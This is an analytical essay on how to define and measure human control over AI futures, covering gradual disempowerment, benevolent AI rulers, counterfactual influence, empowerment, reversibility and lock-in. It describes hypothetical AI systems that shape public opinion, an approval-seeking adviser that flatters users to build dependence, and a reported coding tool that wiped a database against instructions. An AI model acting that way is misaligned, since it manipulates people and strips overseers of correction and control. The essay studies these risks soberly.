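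The same paper describes an argument that the relevant reasons are normative, meaning the considerations that count in favour of an action rather than whatever motivates the person in charge. This brings tracking much closer to judging whether the outcome is good. An AI that overrode people's wishes for their own benefit might then satisfy the tracking condition better than an obedient one, and only the tracing condition could rule this out as human control.

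*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. An axis needs degrees, so anyone using the account's conditions to place futures along one would have to add their own scale.

### How people could stop steering without noticing

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence over society without any AI seizing power. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures today mostly produce outcomes that people want, at least roughly, but they don't do so automatically. People influence them in two ways.

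*Explicit* influence consists of deliberate acts such as voting, choosing what to buy, striking and boycotting. *Implicit* influence comes from the fact that these systems can't run without human work and thought. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, a customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee, without anyone having to plan for it, because farmers, drivers and baristas all want to be paid. The customer has money to pay them mainly because the customer also does work that somebody needs. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed around 60 percent for more than a century.

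AI would weaken the implicit influence first. Once AI does a job better and more cheaply, firms that keep humans in that job, or insist that humans closely supervise the AI, become less competitive than firms that don't. Governments face similar pressure.

The explicit influence then weakens as well, because much of it depended on people being needed. Households without wages have less to spend, so their purchases have less effect on what the economy produces. A strike achieves nothing at a factory that can run without the strikers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are represented. People can still vote, but they have less to withhold from a government that ignores the result. This would remove a limit on even the cruellest regimes in history, which, Kulveit and colleagues note, still needed people. That need left people some influence and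 helped to bring down regimes that couldn't meet basic human needs.

Each loss also makes the others harder to resist. For example, voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits on changing laws and public opinion.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests how outcomes could begin to depart from human aims in ordinary workplaces. Teams of humans and AIs may produce work that reflects human values less well than the work of humans alone, yet outcompete people working alone because the teams are more efficient. Important work could then drift away from what people value without anyone choosing that result.

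### The verdict on prosperous gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues judge alignment and disempowerment by different standards. They call a social system "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, whereas disempowerment depends on how much influence humans have. They expect systems to eventually drift away from what people want once people lose influence. In the prosperous test scenario, that drift has not made anyone's life worse, but they would still count the scenario as a serious loss because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing.

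Humans also lack control in this scenario if control means effective steering. Suppose a large majority of voters want to move half of the electricity used by data centres to some other purpose, and their parliament passes a law requiring it. The agencies that must carry out the law run on AI, the government depends on taxes from the data centres, and no official can check whether the reports of compliance are true. The voters therefore have no reliable way to achieve their goal or even to find out that they have failed.

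The scenario therefore belongs near the bottom of the axis, although classifying it by formal authority put it on the human side. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same combination, in which humans remain numerous and prosperous and may keep their formal authority while their effective influence disappears. The paper represents human influence with a number from 0 to 1, but notes that any such score depends on judgements about which forms of influence matter. The low score here is for control over the direction of society, although people in this scenario achieve most of what they set out to do in their private lives.

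### The argument that some humans would stay in charge

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author describes as rough notes, makes the most detailed objection. The author accepts that human wages may disappear but argues that humans could still own capital. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, cheap copying could push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax whatever was left. Humans with money would also remain the main customers for culture, so they could still shape it.

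On this view, the likely result is an extreme concentration of power among a few humans. Those few would lose power too only if something else went wrong, usually AI that doesn't do what its owners want. The author asks why the dozens of people who lead the dominant states and AI companies would let themselves lose everything when they could have truthful AI advisers to warn them. The author guesses that the disempowerment of all humans after AI alignment has been solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

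Defenders of the original argument reply that companies, states and other organisations, rather than private individuals, will develop and deploy most AI. These organisations tend to preserve themselves and serve people less well than they appear to. An AI could do exactly what such an organisation requires without serving the aims of anyone in it, including its leader.

The critic's essay describes one way that outcome could arise. Companies might stop offering truthful AI because it makes them look bad, while customers and governments prefer flattery. Eventually, even executives might have no adviser willing to warn them. The author found this more convincing than expected but still doubted that market pressure against the truth would be so strong.

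I think the objection succeeds against the claim that the most likely outcome is *all* humans losing control. It applies less to most people, who own little capital and would lose their influence either way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects instead that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This affects how likely the scenario is, but not where it belongs on the axis, because the test scenario stipulates that the loss happens.

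*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control, and that what matters is whether the decisions are good for humans or are what humans would have wanted. Chin and colleagues could accept that delegation can increase effective control, since people who delegate a task often get more of what they aim for. But being given what one would have wanted differs from setting a goal and achieving it.

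### The verdict on the benevolent dictator

If control only required outcomes to satisfy human preferences, the benevolent AI dictator's subjects would probably have more control than voters do today. Most of them are safe, healthy and content, and the AI probably satisfies more human preferences than any democracy has.

Chin and colleagues' definition gives the opposite result. People can't safely challenge the AI's rules or its idea of human flourishing. Their good health doesn't depend on what they want, because the AI would provide it whether they asked or not. The AI sets the goals in this world, and humans are more like the room whose temperature a thermostat regulates.

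As with gradual disempowerment, the low score is for control over the direction of society. In daily life, people usually get what they choose.

The example of the approving council shows how the two definitions differ. Suppose the council understands none of the drafts, while the AI is informed 90 percent of the time, as in the earlier illustration, and always happens to prefer what the council would. The council then gets its preferred project 90 percent of the time. If having its preferences satisfied were enough for control, the council would be almost completely in control even though it contributed nothing.

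Two AI systems can produce the same results while giving people different degrees of control. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares *corrigible* AI, which accepts correction and acts as an extension of its user, to a pair of prosthetic legs, and an independent agent that looks after someone to bearers carrying that person in a sedan chair. Both may bring the person to the same place, but they differ when the person wants to go somewhere the bearers don't.

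A ruler that aims to satisfy preferences can also succeed by changing them. If people stop wanting a say in the laws, they have one fewer unsatisfied preference, and a definition based on satisfaction would record a gain in control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) avoids this by scoring every outcome against a person's *original* preferences. The paper models someone who relies on an AI adviser and defines that person's disempowerment at time *t* as

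*Dis*ₜ = *V*(alone) − E[*V*ₜ]

Here *V*(alone) is the highest value the person could have achieved without the adviser, judged by their original preferences. E[*V*ₜ] is the expected value, by the same preferences, of how they act after dealing with the adviser. Because both terms use the original preferences, learning to want less does not raise a person's score.

The measure still counts some benefit as control. The paper's breakdown of the index subtracts a credit for a benevolent adviser, so having one lowers the disempowerment score. *Who's in Charge?* instead treats a person's disempowerment as distinct from whether the world matches that person's values.

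### What this does to a chart with two axes

If control means getting what one wants, the two axes of Globaia's chart, control and wellbeing, partly measure the same thing. A change that satisfies more preferences tends to move a future higher on both axes, so the futures will line up along a diagonal even if power over events does not improve people's welfare.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose wellbeing depends only on how far people's preferences are satisfied, and that across the listed futures this is unrelated to how much people set society's aims. Put both on the same scale, with equal spread, and let the chart's maker calculate control as a weighted average in which satisfaction has weight *w*. The correlation between control and wellbeing is then

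*w* / √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²)

With no weight on satisfaction, the correlation is zero, as it should be. It rises to about 0.32 with a weight of a quarter and about 0.71 with a weight of a half. In a chart of these results, the pattern would come from the chart maker's choice of definition of control, but a reader would naturally conclude that humans do well when they keep control.

If satisfied preferences are enough for control, and people fare well when they get what they want, then no future can combine high wellbeing with low control. The benevolent dictatorship would move from that corner of the chart to the one where humans both thrive and rule, and the chart could no longer represent the worry that people might live comfortably without having any say.

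If control means setting goals and achieving them, people can have high or low control with either good or bad outcomes. They may steer effectively towards a disastrous war, or live well under rules they had no part in making. Control and good outcomes will probably still be correlated, because people who can achieve their goals often use that ability to improve their lives. A chart could help to reveal this empirical correlation, provided its maker scores people's ability to achieve goals and doesn't infer it from how well things turned out.

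The overlap can also come from the vertical axis. People who count running one's own life as part of wellbeing will place the benevolent dictator lower on that axis for the same reason they moved it to the left. The two axes will then be correlated again, however carefully they have defined control.

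## Control as counterfactual influence: whether different human choices would change the outcome

Under the counterfactual definition, humans control an outcome to the degree that it would have been different if they had wanted or done something else. If a benevolent dictator would keep his subjects healthy whatever they wanted, for example, they don't control their own health.

A simple measure subtracts one probability from another. For any outcome *x*,

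influence over *x* = P(*x* if humans aim for *x*) − P(*x* if humans aim against *x*)

Political scientists have measured power in a similar way since the 1950s. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl held that one person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other to do something the other would not otherwise do. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* restates his formula, which compares the probability that B does *x* if A performs some act with the probability that B does *x* if A doesn't. The bigger the difference, the more power A has. As an example, Dahl ranked United States senators by their power over foreign and tax legislation. The version above replaces A with humanity and B with the state of the world.

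The score is 1 if the outcome always matches the aim, 0 if the aim makes no difference, and negative if trying to get something makes it less likely. The sunrise, for example, scores 1 − 1 = 0 because it happens whether or not anyone aims for it.

In the protector god's world, scores are high for some decisions and low for others. Suppose the AI leaves schools to people, who usually get the policy they want, but would quietly stop anyone from building a rival AI, since a rival could undo its work. Suppose it would also prevent any nuclear war, accidental or deliberate. The numbers below are illustrative.

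| Outcome | Chance if people aim for it | Chance if people aim against it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new school policy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A rival AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No nuclear war | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Peace in this world would continue even if people tried to end it. But because they want peace and have it, they might well regard it as their own achievement.

Unlike effective steering, counterfactual influence doesn't require reliability. If the policies a government favours happen 30 percent of the time with its support and never without it, the government has an influence of 0.3 even though it usually fails. Influence can also outlast steering. People who build a superintelligence with a fixed goal and give up the means to stop it are no longer steering, but a thousand years later the world would still be different if they had chosen another goal. Their descendants have no influence.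 A chart maker could therefore give this future a very high score or a zero, depending on whether they vary the builders' aims or the descendants' aims.

Placing a whole future on an axis also requires choosing a list of questions and weighting each one. With nine questions like school policy and one like the rival AI, all weighted equally, the protector god's world averages 0.72. If the rival AI gets half the total weight, because so much else depends on it, the average falls to 0.4. The result also depends on whose aims vary, since one voter's change of mind almost never changes an election.

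People can't work out the score from the historical record either, because it covers only what happened given the aims they had, and the score also depends on what would have happened if they had aimed differently. People who have never tried to build a rival AI have no failures to learn from, and if they do try, the protector god can make each failure look like bad luck.

### Wanting something and doing something about it

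"Aiming" for an outcome includes both wanting it and acting to get it, and these can have very different effects.

A hypothetical AI reads people's wishes from their brains and carries them out. If the people of a town want a bridge but misread the ballot paper and vote it down, the AI builds it anyway. Their actions have no effect on the outcome, which depends only on what they want.

The reverse happens to someone trying to open a safe without knowing the combination. Whether the door opens depends entirely on which numbers they dial, but wanting it open barely helps them dial the right ones.

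The approving council is in a similar position. By refusing to sign anything, it can reduce the chance that a draft takes effect from certainty to zero, so its acts have the greatest possible influence, but its wishes have very little. In the earlier illustration, a council that seldom understood the options still got its favourite project about 73 percent of the time. But if the AI's preferences stay the same, the council's support for a project raises its chance of being chosen by only 5 percentage points. The rest of the council's success comes from the AI happening to agree with it.

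The economist Amartya Sen, whose *Liberty as Control* (1982) examines how freedom relates to control, thought that a person's wishes could secure their liberty even when they did nothing. Pettit's *Capability and Freedom* (2001) traces this question to Sen's 1970 proof that no rule for turning individual preferences into a consistent social ranking can work for every set of preferences, respect unanimous ones, and let at least two people each decide something within their own private sphere. Critics asked what it means for a person to "decide" something. One answer is that the person's choice determines what happens, which gives them *direct* liberty. Sen also accepted *indirect* liberty, where what the person would have chosen determines what happens even though they make no choice.

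Sen's example is an unconscious patient. The doctors know that the patient would refuse a certain treatment, and they withhold it although they think this lowers the chance of recovery. The patient does nothing, yet Sen considered the patient's liberty well served.

Pettit agrees, but he also requires that people get what they want *because* they want it, and that they could get the alternative if they wanted that instead. Otherwise, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. The difference between the two probabilities already deals with this case, because the prisoner stays inside whatever they want, so their influence is 1 − 1 = 0.

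Pettit's other condition, which is harder to meet, is that a person's preferences must not prevail merely because someone more powerful allows it. According to Pettit, a servant who gets their way only while the master is in a good mood is not free, even if the mood lasts for years. He argues, much as he does about the prisoner, that without this condition people could make themselves free by learning to flatter their masters. The probability measure does not capture this difference, because school policy scores 0.8 whether people's power over schools is secure or depends on someone else's permission.

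Pettit is concerned with dependence on another's will, though one could object that all influence depends on something outside a person's control, as a farmer's influence over the harvest depends on rain. He accepts that dependence on another's will comes in degrees, according to how hard it would be for others to impose their will, and the protector god could impose its will with almost no effort.

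Pettit also describes *virtual* control, in which people leave an arrangement alone only because it suits them and would revise it if it stopped doing so. *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* treats this as separate from the distinction between direct and indirect freedom. A board that never interferes with a good manager has virtual control of the firm if it would notice a bad one and act. People who don't know that the protector god exists lack virtual control over it because they can't review its performance.

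Even strong influence may not amount to control. Pettit (2013) argues in *Democratic control* that people control a state only if their influence also pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. In a bank run, for example, depositors withdraw their money because they fear that their bank will fail, and the withdrawals make it fail. Their actions decide the outcome, but it is the one they were all trying to avoid.

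For a control axis, sensitivity to wishes is therefore closer to the ordinary meaning of control than sensitivity to acts is. But it isn't sufficient, because if the AI that builds bridges misreads what the town wants, nothing the townspeople do can correct the mistake.

### People who are never overruled, but would be

Suppose people under the protector god AI never want anything it would prevent. The AI never has to intervene, and everything happens as the people decide. It is not obvious whether they are in control.

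Philosophers have argued about a version of this case with only one person. Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) attacks the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not reveal himself. Black watches Jones make up his mind, and if Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will use a threat, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain to make him decide to do it and then do it. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black.

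Jones's influence over the action is zero, because he would have done it whichever way he was inclined. Yet he did deliberate and decide. Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, describes this combination using a distinction he developed partly with Mark Ravizza. *Regulative control* requires more than one path to be genuinely open to a person. *Guidance control* requires only that the person guides their own behaviour as free agents do, even if no other path is open. In Fischer's version of the story, Jones votes for Gore after serious thought, unaware of a brain implant that would have made him choose Gore if he had been about to choose Bush. Jones has guidance control of his vote but not regulative control.

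On the guidance view, people are in control if the AI never overrules them. Their own reasoning produces everything that happens, and history goes as it would have without the AI, so it would be odd to say they had lost control because of an AI that never intervened.

The opposite answer is that they are responsible for what they do but don't control the outcome. Frankfurt writes of Jones, "What action he performs is not up to him." His argument is about responsibility, and *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that one can accept it by holding that responsibility doesn't require control. Some philosophers reject his claim about responsibility too. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that such stories should not change the mind of anyone who thinks responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise.

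Other critics look for alternatives that Jones still has. He could at least have shown the brain activity that would have triggered the implant. Fischer calls this a "flicker of freedom" and thinks it too slight to matter, because the brain activity is involuntary. People under the protector god might have a more substantial alternative. If the AI spoils their project only after they have founded a laboratory and started work on a rival, they have freely chosen to try, even though they don't control the result.

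Fischer also discusses an example from the philosopher Keith Wyma, who remembers learning to ride a bicycle while his father ran alongside, ready to catch him. Wyma thinks the success was his own, because he could have wobbled badly enough to need help and didn't. By that reasoning, people could take credit for a peace they kept without help, but not for the peace in Tegmark's scenario, where the protector god has already had to avert an accidental nuclear war.

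A case in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* supports the same conclusion. John sees a child struggling in the sea and decides not to help, but the child would have drowned even if he had tried. John may be responsible for his decision, but he does not seem responsible for failing to save the child. Likewise, a generation that decides against building a rival AI may be responsible for that decision even though it could not have brought a rival into existence.

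Regulative control is more useful than guidance control for a control axis. Guidance control would give the same score to a world with an all-powerful AI on standby and a world with no such AI, as long as nobody wanted anything forbidden. The drawback of regulative control is that, on the forbidden questions, an AI that never intervenes scores the same as one that sabotages a laboratory every week. A chart maker who cares about that difference would need to separately record how often the AI intervenes.

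### Counting the outcomes people can reach

The measure used so far handles one yes-or-no question at a time. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure that covers many possible outcomes together. They wanted a quantity that any animal or robot could usefully try to increase, whatever its body or surroundings. They were partly inspired by the board game Othello, in which players with more available moves do better on average.

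They treat the connection between an agent's actions and what it later senses as a communication channel. In information theory, the *capacity* of a channel is the most information that the received signal can contain about the signal sent. Here the agent sends a signal by acting and receives it through its own senses some number of steps later. Its empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

empowerment = max *I*(actions; later sensor state)

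*I* stands for mutual information, the average number of bits of information that the later sensor state contains about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

An agent that can reliably reach any one of eight outcomes, and can tell them apart, has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. Sixteen outcomes would give it 4 bits. An agent with eight buttons that all do the same thing has 0 bits. Unreliable results also lower empowerment. A yes-or-no choice that always works gives 1 bit, but the school policy, with its probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, gives only about 0.53 bits.

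If school policy instead went against people's choices 90 percent of the time, the capacity would still be 0.53 bits, because capacity measures how much actions affect the outcome, regardless of whether anyone wants that effect. The difference between the probabilities would drop from 0.8 to −0.8.

Empowerment also doesn't measure whether the options are worth having. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a creature living in total darkness that can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. The creature's empowerment is higher if it keeps this ability, whether or not the flash is useful. By the same measure, a prisoner who can choose among eight dinners has 3 bits of empowerment, while someone who can only choose between prison and freedom has 1.

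This is a serious problem for classifying AI futures, because an AI may remove only a few options, but important ones. If humanity could reach 1,024 distinguishable futures and an AI blocked just one of them, empowerment would fall from 10 bits to about 9.999. It would fall by the same amount whether the blocked future was one with a rival AI or one where postboxes were a slightly different shade.

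Another measure, POWER, averages the best result an agent could achieve over a range of possible goals, so it takes account of what options are worth. But *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* objects that POWER does not distinguish control from luck, because an agent that receives rewards whatever it does would have high POWER without controlling anything.

Empowerment also counts only the effects that an agent perceives. Klyubin and colleagues point out that making a particular neuron fire adds nothing to your empowerment if you never notice any result, even if a neurosurgeon could see it fire. They defined empowerment this way so that measuring it would not require an outside view of the world. This is a problem for a control axis, because an AI that changed nothing but showed people convincing footage of whatever they had ordered would give them as many bits of empowerment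 as one that carried out the orders.

### When the AI shapes the wishes

The definition of empowerment assumes that an agent is free to choose any sequence of actions. If an AI left people able to reach all eight outcomes but persuaded everyone to pick the same one, their empowerment would still be 3 bits.

The difference between two probabilities has a similar weakness. Suppose school policy still follows public opinion, with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but the AI now runs the news and tutors the children. The public comes to favour a policy 95 percent of the time if the AI likes it, and only 5 percent of the time if the AI dislikes it. The public's influence is still 0.8, but the AI's influence over school policy is (0.95 − 0.05) × 0.8 = 0.72. Both numbers are high because the AI influences policy by shaping public opinion.

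Asking people whether they feel overruled wouldn't expose this. The advice-channel paper mentions the political theorist Steven Lukes, who in 1974 counted shaping people's wants as a form of power. One sign of this kind of power is that the people affected report no grievance.

Outside influence on people's wishes can't always destroy their control, since everyone gets some wishes from parents, teachers and friends. A better test would vary what the AI wants as well as what people want. An honest teacher presents the same evidence whatever conclusion they would like the class to reach, so the teacher's preferences have no effect on the class's opinion. The AI in the example fails this test because public opinion follows its preferences almost perfectly. If an AI passed the test, people would still respond to evidence and could still change their wishes, but not because a more powerful party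 wanted them to.

### Growing reliance on advice

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models a related loss of control, in which an AI can only give advice and a person gradually stops overruling it. Its index of disempowerment, described earlier, compares what the person could have achieved alone with what they get after interacting with the adviser.

In each round, the person follows the advice with probability *ε* and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Their reliance then changes:

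*ε*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ*)*ε*ₜ + *η*(1 − *ε*ₜ)

Here *η* is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance, and *δ* is how fast reliance fades. The paper's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way without help. The driver still wants to reach the same places but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

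The paper measures the loss of control by what the person can *guarantee*, meaning the result they can secure whatever the adviser says. In its smallest example, the person chooses in each round between a hard task that they value at 1 and an easy one that they value at 0. Without the adviser, they would always do the hard task. The adviser recommends the easy one, so a person with reliance *ε* can guarantee an average of only 1 − *ε* per round.

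The adviser in the example acts to maximize approval. It can give the most helpful answer, or it can send a flattering message that builds dependence but gets 0.1 less approval in that round. People who rely on the adviser question it less and rate it more highly, so one flattering message to a new user, which raises reliance by 0.01, also raises approval by 0.01 in every later round. Whether this gain exceeds the initial loss depends on how many rounds are left. If each round counts for 5 percent less than the one before, the message adds about 0.097 over a session of fifteen rounds, slightly less than the 0.1 lost, and about 0.102 over sixteen. The adviser's best strategy is therefore to build dependence in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen.

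The effect is small over sixteen rounds, when only one flattering message is worth sending and it raises reliance to just 1 percent. The large losses occur in long relationships. If the sessions never end and reliance doesn't fade, then with the same numbers it is worth sending 64 flattering messages in a row, after which the person follows the advice about 47 percent of the time. If each round counts for only 1 percent less than the one before, the person follows it about 90 percent of the time.

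A test on the first day would show the person ignoring the adviser and fully in control. The paper proves that no check of initial reliance can usefully limit the eventual loss unless it also accounts for how far ahead the adviser looks. Someone scoring a future by counterfactual influence would therefore have to measure that influence again as the relationship went on.

These are mathematical results, not observations of real users, and they depend on strong assumptions. The paper calls its equation for reliance a deliberate caricature, and it assumes rather than derives that reliance increases approval. The result that more reliance never increases what a person can guarantee requires an adviser that can recommend anything the person could do. The paper also assumes that the person either obeys the advice or ignores it, and never uses it to make a better plan. A driver, for example, might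 guess from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and take a third route. Leaving out this possibility probably overstates the loss for people who think about the advice they get.

The model also assumes that the person's wishes stay fixed, and the paper leaves changes in them to future work. The model therefore applies to the driver who can no longer find the way, but not to the public whose opinions on schools come from the AI.

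### The protector god's permission

The paper also considers a kind adviser, which always recommends what the person would have done anyway. The person loses nothing in practice, so the index of disempowerment is zero. But the paper concludes that kindness does not restore the guarantee, because the person can still guarantee only 1 − *ε* and couldn't resist if the adviser stopped being kind.

The protector god has this kind of power over a whole world. If we hold its character fixed and vary only what people want, they have a lot of influence over schools and most of ordinary life, but none over rival AIs or nuclear war. If we count only what people could secure *whatever the AI wanted*, they have almost no influence, because an almost all-powerful AI could take over the schools as easily as it stops a war.

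One argument for keeping the AI's character fixed is that it is as much a fact about that world as the climate. Another is that people's influence in any society depends on restraint by others. Voters, for example, can choose a government only if the army doesn't seize power. But a coup requires the cooperation of many soldiers, some of whom may refuse, whereas the protector god can act without anyone's cooperation. According to Conn, it aims to maximise human happiness, so people would presumably keep their say over schools only as long as the AI thought this made them happier.

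Under the basic definition, which varies only human aims, the protector god's world belongs near the middle of the axis. It ranks above the benevolent dictator's world, where the universal rules would be the same whatever people wanted, but well below where it ranked on formal authority. The gatekeeper's world should score higher than either, because that AI has no preferences about how people live and no reason to interfere except over superintelligence. People under the protector god would probably overestimate their control, since they can't tell whether a failure was bad luck or the AI's interference.

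## Control as reversibility: whether humans can change course later

On a control axis based on reversibility, humans control a future to the extent that they keep a practical ability to undo decisions or to replace whoever or whatever makes them. Suppose a country handed its public services to an AI ten years ago, and most of its citizens now regret it. Their control depends on whether they can take the services back. Chin and colleagues argue that effective steering requires people to be able to reset their goals, but a country can have reversibility without steering towards anything, because its people only need to be able to change course if they come to want to.

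A useful standard is that people can reverse a decision if they can stop carrying it out and then choose again from roughly the options they had before. The standard shouldn't require them to restore the past, because then nobody would ever have had control. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. A parliament can repeal an unjust law but can't give back the years that people spent in prison under it. Passing that law still counts as a reversible decision under this standard, while draining the only marsh where a species lives does not.

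### What changing course requires

People need three things to reverse a decision. The first is the *right* to revoke it or to dismiss whoever made it. As with other formal authority, people can keep this right after they lose the ability to use it.

Humans also need the means to change course: information showing that something has gone wrong, the skills to do the work differently, and a working alternative to switch to.

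Finally, they need to be able to endure the *hardship* of changing course. An island that buys all its electricity from one foreign company may be free to cancel the contract, and may have engineers who could build a power station. But the islanders can't really cancel if everyone would have to spend three winters without heating while it was being built.

The cost of replacing an administrator also affects how much bad government people will put up with. Suppose citizens look ten years ahead and replace an administrator only if they expect keeping it to cost more than replacing it. If a replacement costs 2 percent of one year's national income, they will replace the administrator once it wastes more than 0.2 percent a year. If a replacement costs 30 percent, the administrator can waste almost 3 percent every year without giving them a reason to replace it.

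The dismissible administrator meets all three requirements, because citizens can replace it and their trained civil service could take over its work with tolerable losses. This future belongs near the human end of a reversibility axis, although it fell on the AI side when judged by who had the final say on each decision.

That verdict depends on whether somebody other than the AI sets the civil service's budget and the rules for the next vote, which the scenario leaves open. An AI that makes *every* public decision would control both, so it could, within a single term, make itself impossible to dismiss. Dismissing the AI also doesn't undo what it has already done. If it leases out the country's ports in its first month for 99 years, citizens can replace it when the term ends but will still be bound by the lease.

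If the civil service were removed and nothing else changed, citizens would still have the same constitution and the same vote. But if they voted to change course, nobody would know how to pay the pensions, run the hospitals or balance the electricity grid.

| | With the civil service | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right to dismiss the AI | Yes | Yes |
| Means of switching to another AI | If a suitable one exists | If a suitable one exists |
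| Means of returning to human government | Yes | Not until people relearn the work |
| Independent experts who can check the AI's reports | Yes | No |
| Likely cost of ending AI government | Some months of disruption | Failure of services that people need to live |

Citizens without a civil service may still be able to replace one AI with another. That ability has some value, as does the ability to replace one governing party with another. But it does not let them stop being governed by AI. If every available AI came from the same developer, or had the same flaw, switching might make little difference.

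Removing the civil service therefore moves this future a long way towards the AI end, even though the law and the AI's daily conduct stay the same. The same shift could happen even if the civil service stayed, because civil servants who trained for decades without ever governing would probably lose their skill. To keep the option of returning to human government, a country might have to let humans do some of the work even where the AI does it better.

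### Persistence and the way back

Definitions of "loss of control" differ on whether people must be unable to recover it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two that emerged from wide consultation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, a loss that could be temporary. The *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". When an AI coding tool wiped a company's database against instructions, the incident could have counted as loss of control under the first definition but not the second, because people easily regained control of the tool.

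Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort such events on two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI from doing more and by halting whatever process it has started. This gives them three categories:

- *deviation*, which does limited harm and is easy to contain;
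- *bounded loss of control*, which does great harm and is difficult but possible to contain;
- *strict loss of control*, which is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Of these, eight involved bounded loss of control and four involved strict loss of control.

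A harm can have low persistence in this sense and still be irreversible. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones up again. A blackout that engineers ended within a day, for example, would have low persistence even if it had destroyed the only records of who owned what.

Stix and colleagues' graph also can't separate persistence from severity. They found persistence hard to estimate on its own, so they used the same figure for economic damage on both axes, which puts every scenario on the diagonal. They consider the two roughly equivalent for the cases they plotted. But a permanent loss of control that did no economic damage would land in the bottom corner, among the trivial incidents. Prosperous gradual disempowerment is a loss of this kind, and they put disempowerment outside the scope of their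 work. Their scheme is useful for ranking disasters in emergency planning, but it can't serve as a control axis, and Chin and colleagues note that it doesn't define control.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and has no realistic means of restoring it. Delegation, however extensive, doesn't qualify as long as people can still replace the systems they rely on and revise the arrangement.

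The paper distinguishes how much influence people have now from how likely they are to keep or regain it. One can be high while the other is low. In one country, an AI might hold all power for two years during an emergency, under an arrangement that reliably returns it to people afterwards. In another, people might make every decision today but be about to give up that power permanently. A chart of present influence alone would put the second country far ahead of the first.

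The paper also warns that a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. A regime that has lasted three hundred years may fall the next year. To call a loss permanent, one has to explain what prevents recovery.

### What could close off the ways back

*Lock-in* is a state of affairs that is practically impossible to change for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could let people create lock-in deliberately. The philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) restates their argument using the example of a government that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last.

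The government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It gives that AGI power over the army and the police, which by then consist largely of machines built to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so no single disaster can destroy them all. Working AGIs may drift as they learn, so the government reloads the original from time to time to check them, as if judges could bring back the people who wrote the American constitution and ask what they meant.

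MacAskill describes other ways for the powerful to extend their control over the future. Rulers might stop dying of old age, or copy themselves, as in his example of a Stalin who fills the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of his own mind. People might choose the preferences of the next generation, whether its members are AIs or children, and might fix their own beliefs so firmly that no evidence could change them. The events that used to upset rulers' plans could also become rarer. A civilisation that had invented everything would face no disruption from new technology, and a world government would face no rivals. MacAskill thinks defence could become much easier than attack once people settle other star systems, which might let every power keep whatever it held.

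Most of these mechanisms remove the means of reversal or make reversal much harder. Choosing the next generation's preferences can leave people with the same right and means to change course, and make it no harder to do so. Citizens might have a vote, an expert civil service and a simple procedure for dismissing their ruler, but never use them because somebody designed the citizens to approve of the ruler. Those citizens are in control under the reversibility definition. Counterfactual influence has the same weakness when an AI shapes what the public wants. In both cases, it helps to check whether people's wishes would change if the ruler's did.

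Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by how predictable the future has become. A feature of the world is locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. MacAskill prefers the term *persistent path-dependence*, meaning effects that could easily have been different, last for a good part of civilisation's future, and predictably change how good that future is. He thinks "lock-in" wrongly suggests a state that nobody can leave, because in some of the cases that worry him most, those in power could change their minds but won't.

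These definitions suit forecasters but are risky for anyone drawing a control axis, because people may still be able to change a predictable outcome. Britain will very probably still drive on the left in fifty years, but that doesn't reduce British voters' control over their roads, because the country could switch sides, as Sweden did in 1967. A dictator's subjects may face an equally predictable future because the dictator will never choose to resign, but they couldn't bring about the change themselves.

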